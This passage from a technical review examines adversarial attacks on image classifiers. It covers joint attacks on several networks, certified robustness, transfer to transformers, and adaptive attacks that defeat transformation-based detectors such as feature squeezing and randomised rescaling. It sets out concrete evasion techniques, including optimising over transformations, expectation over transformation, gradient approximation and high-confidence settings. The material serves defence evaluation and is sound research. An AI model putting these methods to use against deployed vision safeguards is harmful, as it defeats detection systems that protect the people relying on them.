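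The 81.2 percent probably overstates how much the extra networks increase the size of the perturbation. It matches a baseline of 1.38, which He and colleagues give earlier for an undefended network used to test feature squeezing. That attack appears to have been untargeted, and reaching any wrong label is easier than reaching a randomly chosen one. For the 33 images whose target was a digit that attacks commonly produce from the original digit, the mean size was 1.86, about 35 percent above 1.38. A better comparison would use targeted attacks on the generalist alone, with the same images and targets.

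### What a certificate proves about joint attacks

An attack gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest joint perturbation, because a better attack might find a smaller one. Certification gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a stated size succeeds. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) applies certification to joint vulnerability, its term for the risk that one adversarial example compromises a whole set of models.

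The main method computes an outer bound on the outputs a network could give for inputs within the limit. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the bound, the input is certifiably robust. The bound also includes outputs that no input within the limit produces, so some robust inputs fail the test. The share of robust inputs is therefore at least the share certified, and an uncertified input may or may not have an adversarial example.

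On MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps out of 255), Jonas and Evans certified these shares of the test images:

| System | Certified, averaged outputs | Certified, unanimous label | Clean images rejected when unanimity is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 72.7% | – | – |
| Two networks | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| Ten networks | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

The second column covers systems that add up the networks' scores. The third covers systems that accept a label only if every network outputs it. A certificate for the averaged outputs also covers unanimity, because if all the networks ranked the same wrong label above the correct one, the average would too. It does not cover a majority vote. If the correct label trails by 1 on two networks and leads by 5 on a third, the average is correct but two of the three networks are wrong. When Jonas and Evans certified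 each network separately and required a robust majority, they could certify almost none of the test images for a system of five networks.

Most of the increase from 72.7 to 85.6 percent seems to come from each network's specialisation in one digit, so it does not show that each additional network makes a joint attack harder. The single network was trained to resist attacks on all ten digits, while each of the ten networks was trained to resist attacks on images of one digit. Almost any input therefore has a network trained specifically to protect it. For example, the network for the digit 3 could be certified on only 8.5 percent of all images, but on 84.2 percent of the images of a 3, which is close to the rate for the whole system. Ten networks that all had the same training might gain much less.

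The certificates also don't cover perturbations beyond the limit. An attack that restricts only the L2 size, like He and colleagues', can change some pixels by much more than 0.1, so joint attacks of L2 size 2.50 can succeed even when certified rates at the 0.1 limit are high.

### Why joint perturbations transfer better

The linear model gives one reason why joint optimisation improved the transfer of target labels in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the input is also at distance m from the boundary of a new classifier, which has the same cosine c with each of the M classifiers in the attack. The smallest joint perturbation then moves the input a fraction c·s² of the way to the new boundary. With c = 0.1, that fraction is 10 percent when the attack uses one classifier, 31 percent when it uses four and 53 percent when it uses ten.

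One factor of s comes from the joint perturbation's greater length, and the other from its better direction. At equal length, a perturbation optimised against four classifiers moves the input 1.75 times as far towards the new classifier's boundary as one optimised against a single classifier. To fool the new classifier, the single-model perturbation must grow to 10m and the four-classifier one to 5.7m. Each classifier added to the optimisation reduces the required length by less than the last, and the length never falls below 3.2m. If c is zero, the perturbation doesn't transfer, however many classifiers it was optimised against.

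This model assumes that networks share directions but doesn't explain where those directions lie or why they exist. According to the shared-subspace explanation, many directions fool each network, and the sets for different networks overlap. The gradient is only the steepest of these directions, so two networks can have orthogonal gradients and still share many less steep directions that fool both. Joint optimisation searches for these shared directions explicitly, whereas a single-model attack finds them only by chance. This explanation is consistent with both orthogonal gradients and well-aligned boundaries.

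The shared-feature explanation for the overlap is that networks trained on similar images learn to associate some of the same patterns with a label, including patterns that people would not notice. A perturbation that adds the patterns for a target label can then move many networks towards that label. If this explanation is right, images made on networks with more widely shared features should transfer better, even when the attack uses only one network.

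In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report results that fit this prediction. They attacked four small networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested the examples on eight larger networks, also in both versions. Every attack used the same 2,000 ImageNet images and the same L-infinity limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

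| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks to learn similar robust features and therefore to share a weakness. The informative comparison is within each column, because the two kinds of target may differ in accuracy on clean images. Changing only the surrogate's training lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained targets by 35 points. This result supports a role for shared features but doesn't identify them.

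### Joint examples and human viewers

If joint examples contain real features of the target label, they might influence people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised images against ten ImageNet networks. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail a viewer would not see.

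The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbation changed pixels by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was visible but too small to change what a viewer with unlimited time would call the object. To check whether the perturbation just made the image harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the perturbation flipped upside down, which has almost the same statistics. They also tested whether it could steer the choice between two wrong answers by showing objects from neither category, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a cat-or-dog session.

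In one experiment, adversarial examples that transfer strongly between networks influenced the choices of people who saw the images only briefly. An effect on people is hard to attribute to a quirk of one network design, so the result favours the shared-feature explanation. However, the experiment did not test single-model examples, so it does not establish that joint optimisation caused the effect. Participants also had only a brief glimpse and a forced choice, so the result gives no reason to expect that joint examples will mislead someone who can look at a picture normally.

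### Recent results on the number and kind of surrogates

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues can be used to compare one surrogate with four under the same basic attack, images and limit on perturbation size. The single surrogate was ResNet-50, and the joint attack added VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. All four are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. The first four targets in the table are vision transformers or close relatives, which split the image into patches and compute relations between them. The last three are defences meant to clean the image before classifying it.

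| Target | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| HGD (denoiser) | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| NRP (purifier) | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| DiffPure (diffusion-based purifier) | 13.3% | 20.6% |

Joint optimisation more than doubled the untargeted success rate on all four transformers. The comparison changes both the number and the variety of the surrogates, but another result suggests that variety matters a lot. The Ghost method attacks many variants of one surrogate, made by randomly dropping units and perturbing connections. Its success rate on ViT was 18.2 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for four different networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute such weak results to the limited diversity of the variants. In the linear model, the cosine between near-copies is close to 1, so s stays close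 to 1 no matter how many the attacker adds.

An attack that uses a single surrogate can also transfer well. GRA, which used only ResNet-50, fooled ViT 46.3 percent of the time and Swin 70.9 percent, both higher rates than the plain joint attack achieved. A high transfer rate therefore does not prove that an example was optimised jointly.

Getting an unknown network to output a chosen label remains much harder. In the same benchmark, the plain targeted joint attack produced the target label on fewer than 1 percent of the images for each of the four transformers, but on about 99 percent or more for three convolutional networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues had obtained much higher rates, but all their networks were convolutional and their perturbations were larger. Better methods have raised the rates on transformers. MBA, which samples many versions of a network during extra training, reached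 14.8 percent on ViT and 68.5 percent on Visformer. M3D, which trains a generator to produce the perturbations, reached 32.5 and 76.4 percent. According to the benchmark, the theory behind M3D relates transfer to the attack's error on the surrogates and the largest discrepancy between them. Adding surrogates may therefore not help if the attack fails on some of them.

Experiments with transformers as surrogates show a similar gap between architectures. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) attacked four equally weighted transformers with an L-infinity limit of 16. With the basic iterative attack, the examples fooled seven other transformers 47.8–63.6 percent of the time and four ordinarily trained convolutional networks 32.6–38.8 percent of the time. Their own method, which also randomises the surrogates' internal computations, raised these rates to 92.7–99.1 percent for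 the transformers and 84.5–90.3 percent for the convolutional networks.

The plain attack was weak partly because it stopped too early. After ten steps, it had fooled two of its own surrogates on fewer than 80 percent of the images. When Cao and colleagues changed only the step size, tripling it, average success rose from 70.5 to 87.1 percent on transformers and from 48.1 to 65.5 percent on convolutional networks. Larger steps probably also produced larger perturbations within the same limit, since ten small steps reach the limit at a pixel only if they all go in the same direction. Two attacks with the same L-infinity limit can therefore differ in L2 size, so comparing them fairly requires reporting both.

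### Separating size, transfer and stability

Joint examples often have larger perturbations than single-model ones and often transfer better, but neither property guarantees the other, or better survival under image transformations. In the linear case, the smallest joint perturbation for two orthogonal classifiers is 41 percent longer than a single-model one, but it only just reaches each boundary. Any transformation that weakens its effect on a classifier restores that classifier's correct label, just as it would for the smaller perturbation. Extra size makes an example more stable only if it carries the input beyond a classifier's boundary, as happens for a network that is easier to fool than the rest.

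A perturbation can also transfer without being stable, or be stable without transferring. Suppose that two networks respond to the same fine-grained pattern. A perturbation made of this pattern transfers perfectly between them, but blurring the image averages it away. A coarse pattern that only one network responds to would survive blurring but not transfer.

Some attacks aim at both properties through a common mechanism. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, look for adversarial examples in regions where the attack loss is flat. They combine two measures over all images within a small radius ξ of the example: the largest rise in the loss, and ξ times the largest gradient. Either measure alone can make a region look flat despite a sharp rise nearby, a problem they call deceptive flatness. In a flat region, a small change to the image raises the surrogate's loss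 only slightly. If another network's loss surface resembles a slightly displaced copy of the surrogate's, the example is likely to fool that network too. Zhang and colleagues report better transfer than six earlier attacks. However, they measure flatness under small changes to individual pixels, and shifting an image by several pixels can change it far more. The sum-of-losses objective contains no flatness term.

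The benchmark provides some evidence that transfer and stability do not always go together. PI-FGSM, a single-surrogate attack, spreads the part of each step that exceeds the pixel limit over neighbouring pixels. Compared with the basic attack on the same surrogate, it did worse on Swin (20.6 against 28.1 percent) but much better against DiffPure (38.3 against 13.3 percent). The plain joint attack did better than PI-FGSM on Swin (65.3 percent) but worse against DiffPure (20.6 percent). The evidence is indirect, because success against a purifier depends on whether the perturbation survives the cleaning and whether what remains fools the classifier behind it. PI-FGSM also transferred better than the basic attack to other convolutional networks, which may account for part of its advantage against DiffPure.

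A tester needs to compare each joint example with a single-model example that has the same source image, target label and L2 size. If the sizes differ, a difference in detection could come from size alone. The fixed size penalty in Nesti and colleagues' objective does not ensure equal sizes.

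## Why joint attacks are a harder test for transformation detectors

### A transformed network is another classifier

In an input-transformation detector, the transformation and the network that follows it map the original image to label probabilities, so together they are also a classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write this classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the transformation and f is the network. The detector therefore measures how much two classifiers, f(x) and f(g(x)), disagree.

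Suppose an image has two pixels, and a linear network scores a wrong label using a weight of 2 on the left pixel and 0 on the right. If the score has to rise by 1 to change the label, the smallest successful perturbation adds 0.5 to the left pixel. A blur that replaces both pixels with their average cuts the change in the left pixel to 0.25 and the rise in the score to 0.5, so the correct label returns. Blurring the image has the same effect here as changing both weights to 1. Adding 0.5 to both pixels fools the network with either set of weights. This perturbation is 41 percent longer, and blurring leaves it unchanged.

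A detection rate measured on standard examples therefore measures how often they fail to transfer. The attacker optimised them against f alone, and the detector catches those that do not transfer to f(g(x)). As with two separate networks, a perturbation optimised against both could still fool both, even if transfer is poor.

### Counting the classifiers

In a voting system, each detector compares its own network with N transformed versions of that network. A system of M networks thus contains M(N + 1) classifiers, or twelve for three networks and three transformations. An image gets one label from all the networks and no flag from any detector only if all twelve roughly agree. The four kinds of adversarial example differ in how many of the twelve the attacker optimises against:

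| Kind of example | Classifiers in the objective | Classifiers left to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model, standard | 1 | 11 |
| Joint, standard | 3 | 9 |
| Single-model, transformation-robust | 4 | 8 |
| Joint, transformation-robust | 12 | 0 |

Adding networks B and C to the objective makes the label vote fail, but it does not directly lower the score of network A's detector, which compares A only with transformed versions of A. Lowering that score directly requires including the transformations in the objective. Joint standard examples may still be somewhat harder to detect, because joint examples tend to transfer better to classifiers outside the objective, including the transformed versions of A.

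Against majority votes, two networks and their six transformed versions are enough, because the third detector can raise only one flag.

### The extended objective

Let T₀ leave the image unchanged and let T₁ to T_N be the detector's transformations. The attacker minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ L(fᵢ(Tⱼ(x + r)), t) + k · ‖r‖₂², with i from 1 to M and j from 0 to N

For three networks and three transformations, the double sum has 12 loss terms, and each step takes 12 forward and 12 backward passes instead of three of each. If every loss is close to zero, all 12 classifiers give the target label almost all of the probability, so the detectors have very little disagreement to measure. In the linear model with a common cosine of 0.5, fooling 12 classifiers takes a perturbation only 11 percent longer than fooling three.

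The detector's distance measure determines how small the losses must be. Feature squeezing uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two outputs, which ranges from 0 to 2. If both outputs give the target a probability of at least 1 − d, their L1 distance is at most 2d. With a loss of 0.05 on both the image and its copy, each output gives the target a probability of about 0.95, which keeps the L1 distance below 0.1.

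The KL divergence has no such limit, because it also depends on ratios between very small probabilities. Suppose the network gives the target a probability of 0.95 on both the image and the copy, but gives another label 0.05 on the image and 10⁻¹⁰ on the copy. That label alone adds 1.0 to the divergence. Someone testing a KL detector should compute the score of every example instead of relying on low losses, and can add the score to the objective.

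### Random transformations

The extended objective assumes that the attacker knows each transformation exactly. A detector that adds fresh noise to every image, or shifts it by a random distance, has no fixed T₁ to put into the sum. The standard solution in published evaluations is expectation over transformation, which replaces the loss on one copy with the average loss over the distribution from which the detector draws:

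E[L(f(T(x + r)), t)], with T drawn at random

The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it at each step by sampling several transformations and averaging the resulting gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step gave useful gradients against a network that randomly switches off some of its internal units.

The attack is stronger when the attacker draws new random transformations at every step. Xie and colleagues had proposed a defence that rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and pads it at random to 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 combinations. When they attacked a small, fixed set of combinations, the network still classified 32.8 percent of the images correctly. They considered a much larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution of combinations and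 reduced the accuracy to zero, changing no pixel value by more than 0.031 (8 steps out of 255). The accuracy was zero even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

A reported success rate depends heavily on the number of runs an example must pass. An example that evades a randomized detector 90 percent of the time passes all of ten independent runs only 35 percent of the time. If the real system checks each image once, the single-run rate is the relevant one.

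### Transformations without a useful gradient

Reducing an image to 1-bit colour depth rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Moving a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 does not change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues therefore run the real transformation on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the transformation roughly preserves the image, the simplest approximation treats its output as equal to its input. The attacker then uses the network's ordinary gradient, computed at the transformed image g(x) instead of at x.

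The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using it on the forward pass as well as the backward pass worked much worse in their tests, or failed completely, presumably because the attack then optimises against a different classifier from the real one.

Athalye and colleagues used these methods to attack five transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed as defences: cropping and rescaling, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression, and two ways of rebuilding the image from parts of itself or of clean images. The strongest defence had kept accuracy above 60 percent in Guo and colleagues' tests. The attack reduced accuracy to zero and obtained the target label on every image, with a root-mean-square change of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255). These defences classify only the transformed copy, whereas a detector compares it with the original.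 To evade a detector, the example must therefore also fool the network on the untransformed image, which adds one more loss to the objective.

### The dispute over feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' detector takes the largest L1 distance between a network's outputs on an image and on its "squeezed" copies. One copy has reduced colour depth, and another has median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reported that median smoothing alone separated Carlini-Wagner examples from clean images with 98.80 percent accuracy on MNIST and 87.50 percent on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean images. The attack did not take the detector into account. Xu and colleagues left attacks that do to later research and expected them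 to be difficult.

He and colleagues tried it the same year with a detector-aware attack, usually called an adaptive attack, which they optimised using knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. They ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave the two gradients equal weight. They left the version with reduced colour depth out of the gradient calculation because rounding destroys the gradient, but included it when computing the detector's score. They kept only examples that scored below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST.

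The attack succeeded on every image tested, against both the combined detector and each transformation used alone as a defence. The table gives the mean L2 size of the perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing (2 × 2 pixels) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Reduced colour depth (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

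On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had a mean detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so on average they were more stable under squeezing. The perturbations were also faint, with a root-mean-square change of about 3 steps out of 255. On MNIST, the change was about 17 percent of the brightness range, which is easy to see.

Evading both transformations on CIFAR-10 oddly took a smaller perturbation than evading reduced colour depth alone. An example that passes the combined detector will nearly always fool the network on the colour-reduced copy too, so the figure of 0.945 for reduced colour depth alone probably overstates the perturbation needed. The search for those examples optimised against the plain network, without gradients from any transformed copy, and kept the examples that happened to still fool the network after colour rounding.

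Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper, published in 2018. Against eleven attacks that ignored the detector, they now reported detecting 98 percent of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and 86 percent on ImageNet. They then ran He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST network with a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. The 1-bit squeezer normally turns a pixel white if its value is above 0.5. As a countermeasure, they replaced this fixed cutoff with a random one centred on 0.5. Finally, they let the attacker respond by optimising against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The table gives the attacker's success rates.

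| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely label | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The last column shows a joint attack on three transformed versions of one network. It recovered more than half of the success that randomness had removed for the first two goals, and all of it for the least likely label. But the mean L2 size of the perturbation rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for any wrong label and from 4.67 to 5.76 for the least likely one, and many of the images looked suspicious or were unrecognisable. When Xu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 0.3, the attack on the fixed cutoff succeeded on 1 percent of the images for any wrong label and on none for the two targeted goals.

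They were right that a success rate means little without a limit on the perturbation. But they ran these tests only on MNIST, whose nearly black-and-white images suit this detector particularly well, so the reply does not address the faint perturbations on CIFAR-10. The much lower threshold is also easier to stay below than it seems. With two labels, if the target's logit leads by at least 1.7 on both the image and its copies, the score is guaranteed to be below 0.3076. A lead of about 6.5 guarantees a score below the lower threshold of 0.0029.

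### Evading the detector through confidence alone

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which is the lead that the target's logit must reach before the attack stops raising it. Xu and colleagues had used a setting of 10. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) raised the setting, kept the same networks and detection thresholds, and left the detector out of the optimisation. The table gives the results for untargeted attacks on 100 images from each dataset.

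| Confidence setting | MNIST, evaded | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, evaded | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 40 | 87% | 3.59 | – | – |
| 50 | – | – | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | – | – | 100% | 2.83 |

Targeted attacks at the highest settings evaded the detector 97 to 100 percent of the time. At low settings, EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, evaded it more often than the original attack did.

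On MNIST, the objection about visible changes still applies, since the successful attacks changed at least one pixel by most of its range. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.13 for an untargeted attack at a setting of 50. That is well above the limit of 0.031 common in other studies, but Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal. Xu and colleagues' own results had also suggested that larger changes can help attacks evade their detector. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21 percent of successful FGSM examples, and they suspected this was because FGSM makes larger changes than the more refined attacks.

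These are all standard single-model examples, yet they survive the transformations. A comparison between joint and single-model examples can therefore be misleading even if neither objective includes a transformation. If the joint examples have a larger logit lead on a network, that network's detector may miss them for that reason alone. A tester should record the lead on every network and the size of the perturbation.

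### When a failed attack proves nothing

Some of Xu and colleagues' success rates, such as 24 percent, are implausibly low for an attacker with no limit on pixel changes. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a 4 with a clean picture of a 9. The network would nearly always output "9", and the detector would flag the picture only about 4 percent of the time, its false-positive rate on MNIST. The search must therefore have missed solutions for many of the images on which it failed.

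A common reason is gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients it follows are useless, even though adversarial examples exist within its limits. Athalye and colleagues identify three ways a defence can cause this. A step such as rounding can make the gradient zero or wrong, randomness can make a single gradient unrepresentative, and a long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or grow without limit. They examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

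They list five signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one. For example, a defence that re-encodes pixel values kept 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67 percent on examples transferred from another network.
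- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100 percent of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries near the image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Allowing larger perturbations does not increase the success rate.

Gradient masking is easier to overlook in a joint attack. If one of twelve classifiers has useless gradients, the other eleven losses can still fall normally, so the problem barely shows in the total loss. The tester can check for this by attacking each transformed network on its own with a very generous perturbation limit. If the attack can't fool that network alone, the tester needs to approximate its gradient or use more random draws before the joint result means anything.

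### Whether many diverse transformations restore protection

If an attacker can include every transformation in the objective, a defender might use so many transformations that the joint attack becomes impractical. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) builds a defence on this idea. It trains a separate network for each transformation, 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100 (a set of small photographs with 100 labels), and combines the networks by voting or averaging. The system tries to output the correct label instead of flagging the image, but its networks work on transformed images, like those in a transformation detector.

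Their main evidence for diversity comes from attacks built on an undefended network by an attacker who knows nothing of the defence. Error rates mostly fell as they added networks. On CIFAR-100, mixed transformations did clearly better than the same number of shifts or rotations. But these are transfer tests, so they do not show how the system performs when the attacker optimises against it.

Meng and colleagues also gave an attacker full knowledge of the 22 CIFAR-100 networks. Their attack picks a network that is still correct, adds a single-step perturbation against it, and repeats until it has fooled enough networks or reached a size limit. The limit applies to the L2 size of the perturbation divided by that of the image. At a limit of 0.05, the attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4 percent of the images. At 0.275, it fooled the vote on 71.8 percent, and the average example fooled 18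 of the 22 networks.

They argue that such attacks require a lot of computation and are easy to notice. The strongest took 34 seconds per image, 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network, and distorted the images heavily. The distortion does hinder the attacker, but the long running time is a weak defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The attack was also fairly crude, because it added up separate perturbations instead of minimising a joint loss, and a better one might need less distortion.

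In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used the same 72 transformations on MNIST to test whether the protection came from the transformations or from the number of networks. Of these transformations, 14 were reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns, and 58 were irreversible, such as blurring, compression and noise. For the reversible group, they could compute a perturbation on the transformed image and map it back to the original.

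Examples made against one network in the reversible group transferred well to the others when they came from an iterative gradient attack that changed pixels by up to 0.3. They fooled another network about 60 percent of the time on average and lowered the combined accuracy of all 14 networks to 33 percent. Examples from the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that works, hardly transferred. When aimed at a single network, these attacks left the combined accuracy at about 97 percent.

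Liao and colleagues then combined the perturbations computed for all the networks that were still correct. Accuracy fell to around 70 percent when the underlying attack was Carlini-Wagner and to around 20 percent when it was DeepFool. This is fairly direct evidence that attacking transformed networks together is a harder test than attacking one. However, part of the difference comes from perturbation size. The combined perturbations could reach 0.3 of the image's L2 norm, while those made for a single network were mostly between 0.10 and 0.15.

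Networks with irreversible transformations were around 50 percent accurate under the iterative gradient attack, about 10 points better than the reversible group. Adding more of these networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that the limited protection comes mainly from the irreversible transformations, and that adding networks does not increase it.

Even the 50 percent accuracy probably overstates how well the defence works. Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible group only with transferred examples, because they could not map perturbations back through the transformations. Gradient approximation avoids that problem because it does not need an inverse. A joint attack that used it could well have reduced the accuracy further.

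The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Adding diverse transformations helped against attackers who did not know about them and made a fully informed attack slower and more visible, but neither study found that it stopped such an attack. Detectors may be more vulnerable, because they run the same network on every copy of the input, while both studies trained a separate network for each transformation. Classifiers that share all their weights are likely to have more weaknesses in common.

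Recent evaluations still have the same limitation. In the 2026 benchmark, the joint attack had a low success rate against the diffusion-based purifier DiffPure, but the purifier was not part of the attack's objective, so this result measures only transfer. A direct test would treat the purifier and the classifier as one function. Because a diffusion model applies many random steps in sequence, this test would have to average over random draws and obtain usable gradients through a long computation.

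## The experiment on three ImageNet networks

Nesti and colleagues included a detector's transformations in the objective of a joint attack and tested the resulting examples on a voting system of three networks. They released the study in January 2021 and revised it that August. The revision has the same design and conclusions, and the same main claims appear in the published article's abstract. The exact rates and AUC changes below come from the January version.

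### Networks, transformations and image sets

Nesti and colleagues downloaded VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-v4 already trained on ImageNet. All three are convolutional and learned from the same photographs, so they probably share more weaknesses than a more varied set would. The attacks are white-box and targeted, with a fixed strength limit of 0.05. If this is the most any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 13 of 255 brightness steps.

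The detectors used ten transformations, one at a time:

| Transformation | Range tested |
|---|---|
| Diagonal shift | up to 45 pixels either way |
| Rotation | up to 25° either way |
| Horizontal shear | −0.175 to 0.175 |
| Scaling | 0.875 to 1.175 times |
| Mirroring | no setting |
| Average blur | 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 pixels |
| Brightness | −35 to +35 |
| Contrast | 0.875 to 1.125 times |
| Reduced colour depth | 4 to 7 bits |
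| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 0.05 |

Nesti and colleagues set the noise to the same strength as the attack so that neither could change the image more than the other.

They first measured how much each transformation lowers a network's accuracy on 10,000 clean images, ten for each ImageNet label. They plot the results only for VGG-19, on an axis from 45 to 75 percent, and report a very similar pattern for the other two networks. The lower accuracy matters because a clean image whose label changes after the transformation is likely to become a false alarm. It does not make the system's answers worse, because the system takes its label from the untransformed image.

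They then made six sets of adversarial examples:

| Set | Optimised to survive | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-BFGS | nothing | 1,000 | testing |
| Standard, Carlini-Wagner | nothing | 1,000 | testing |
| Robust test set | shift, blur, noise | 2,700 | testing |
| Defender's set | shift, blur, noise | 1,000 | building the defence perturbation |
| Attacker's set | shift, blur, noise | 1,000 | building the attacker's own mask |
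| Mask-robust set | shift, blur, noise, attacker's mask | 1,000 | testing the defence perturbation |

Each set also contains the unaltered originals, so it has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The sets of 1,000 have one example for each ImageNet label. The robust test set has nine for each of the first 100 labels and two for each of the other 900, so a tenth of the labels account for a third of the examples.

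For the transformation-robust examples, the attack used the extended objective with three networks and three transformations, and drew new transformation settings at every step. One example took 250 seconds on a workstation with four graphics processors. At that rate, making the 2,700 test examples one after another would take almost eight days.

Nesti and colleagues do not report how often the attack fooled each network. This matters most for the robust sets, because an example that failed to fool a network would still count as adversarial. That network's output would probably stay steady under the transformation, so its detector would appear to have missed an attack, even though the attack had failed.

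### Detection with transformations and voting alone

In the first round of tests, the system took a majority vote of three plain transformation detectors, one for each network. The results are almost all plotted as curves of AUC against transformation strength. The ranges of the vertical axes give bounds on the AUC, assuming that they cover the whole of every curve.

For standard joint examples from the L-BFGS attack, the performance axis starts at 0.93, so every transformation scored about 0.93 or higher at every setting. For Carlini-Wagner examples, the axis starts at 0.70. Nesti and colleagues describe performance on both sets as very good overall, but note that Carlini-Wagner examples were harder to detect and that some transformations lost performance faster at high settings. Contrast, brightness, reduced colour depth and rotation did worse than shifting, scaling, shearing, mirroring,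 blurring and noise.

The difference probably arises because the Carlini-Wagner loss, in its basic setting, stops rewarding confidence once the target label is the top prediction. The example may therefore end up barely past the decision boundary, where a transformation can restore the correct label and still produce only a small KL score. Cross-entropy continues to reward confidence, so a transformation has to move the output much further to restore the correct label. However, optimisation ran for 250 steps with L-BFGS and 500 with Carlini-Wagner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

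Detection was much worse on the robust test set. Nesti and colleagues report that some transformations did worse than chance, with an AUC below 0.5. Gaussian noise did best, with an AUC of about 0.82, the only AUC they state in words for this round. To catch every robust example, however, the noise detector had to flag about half of all clean photographs, which makes it of little practical use for that purpose. The two figures together imply that it caught an average of 64 percent of the robust examples over false-positive rates from 0 to 50 percent.

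The attack used only shifting, blurring and noise, but detection with the other seven transformations got worse too, especially at mild settings. Nesti and colleagues explain that mild transformations resemble one another, and that scaling and shearing move pixels much as a shift does. A defender therefore gains little by picking a transformation that the attacker left out, at least if it is from the same family as one the attacker used.

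Nesti and colleagues also tried applying four transformations in a row, each chosen at random from shifting, blurring and noise. With repeats allowed, there are 81 possible sequences. The random sequences helped against the existing robust examples, but the researchers could still make new ones that survived any of the sequences. They give no figures for this result, so it shows that such examples exist but not how often the attack finds them.

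### Robust examples that look safer than clean images

Nesti and colleagues also compared their final detector, which uses a defence perturbation, with earlier defences. They ran this comparison on Inception-v4 alone because the earlier defences were designed for one network. The comparison includes the JPEG-based VisionGuard, Xie and colleagues' randomised rescaling and padding, and pixel deflection. Pixel deflection swaps nearby pixels and, in its full version, then removes noise with a wavelet filter. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

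| Method | Standard, L-BFGS | Standard, Carlini-Wagner | Robust test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 98.3% / 8.5% | 98.6% / 8.8% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Pixel deflection, basic | 94.8% / 8.3% | 98.2% / 8.2% | 0.4% / 7.1% |
| Pixel deflection with wavelet filter | 98.5% / 12.5% | 98.6% / 12.3% | 4.8% / 11.1% |
| VisionGuard | 99.7% / 6.0% | 99.2% / 7.8% | 4.3% / 14.9% |
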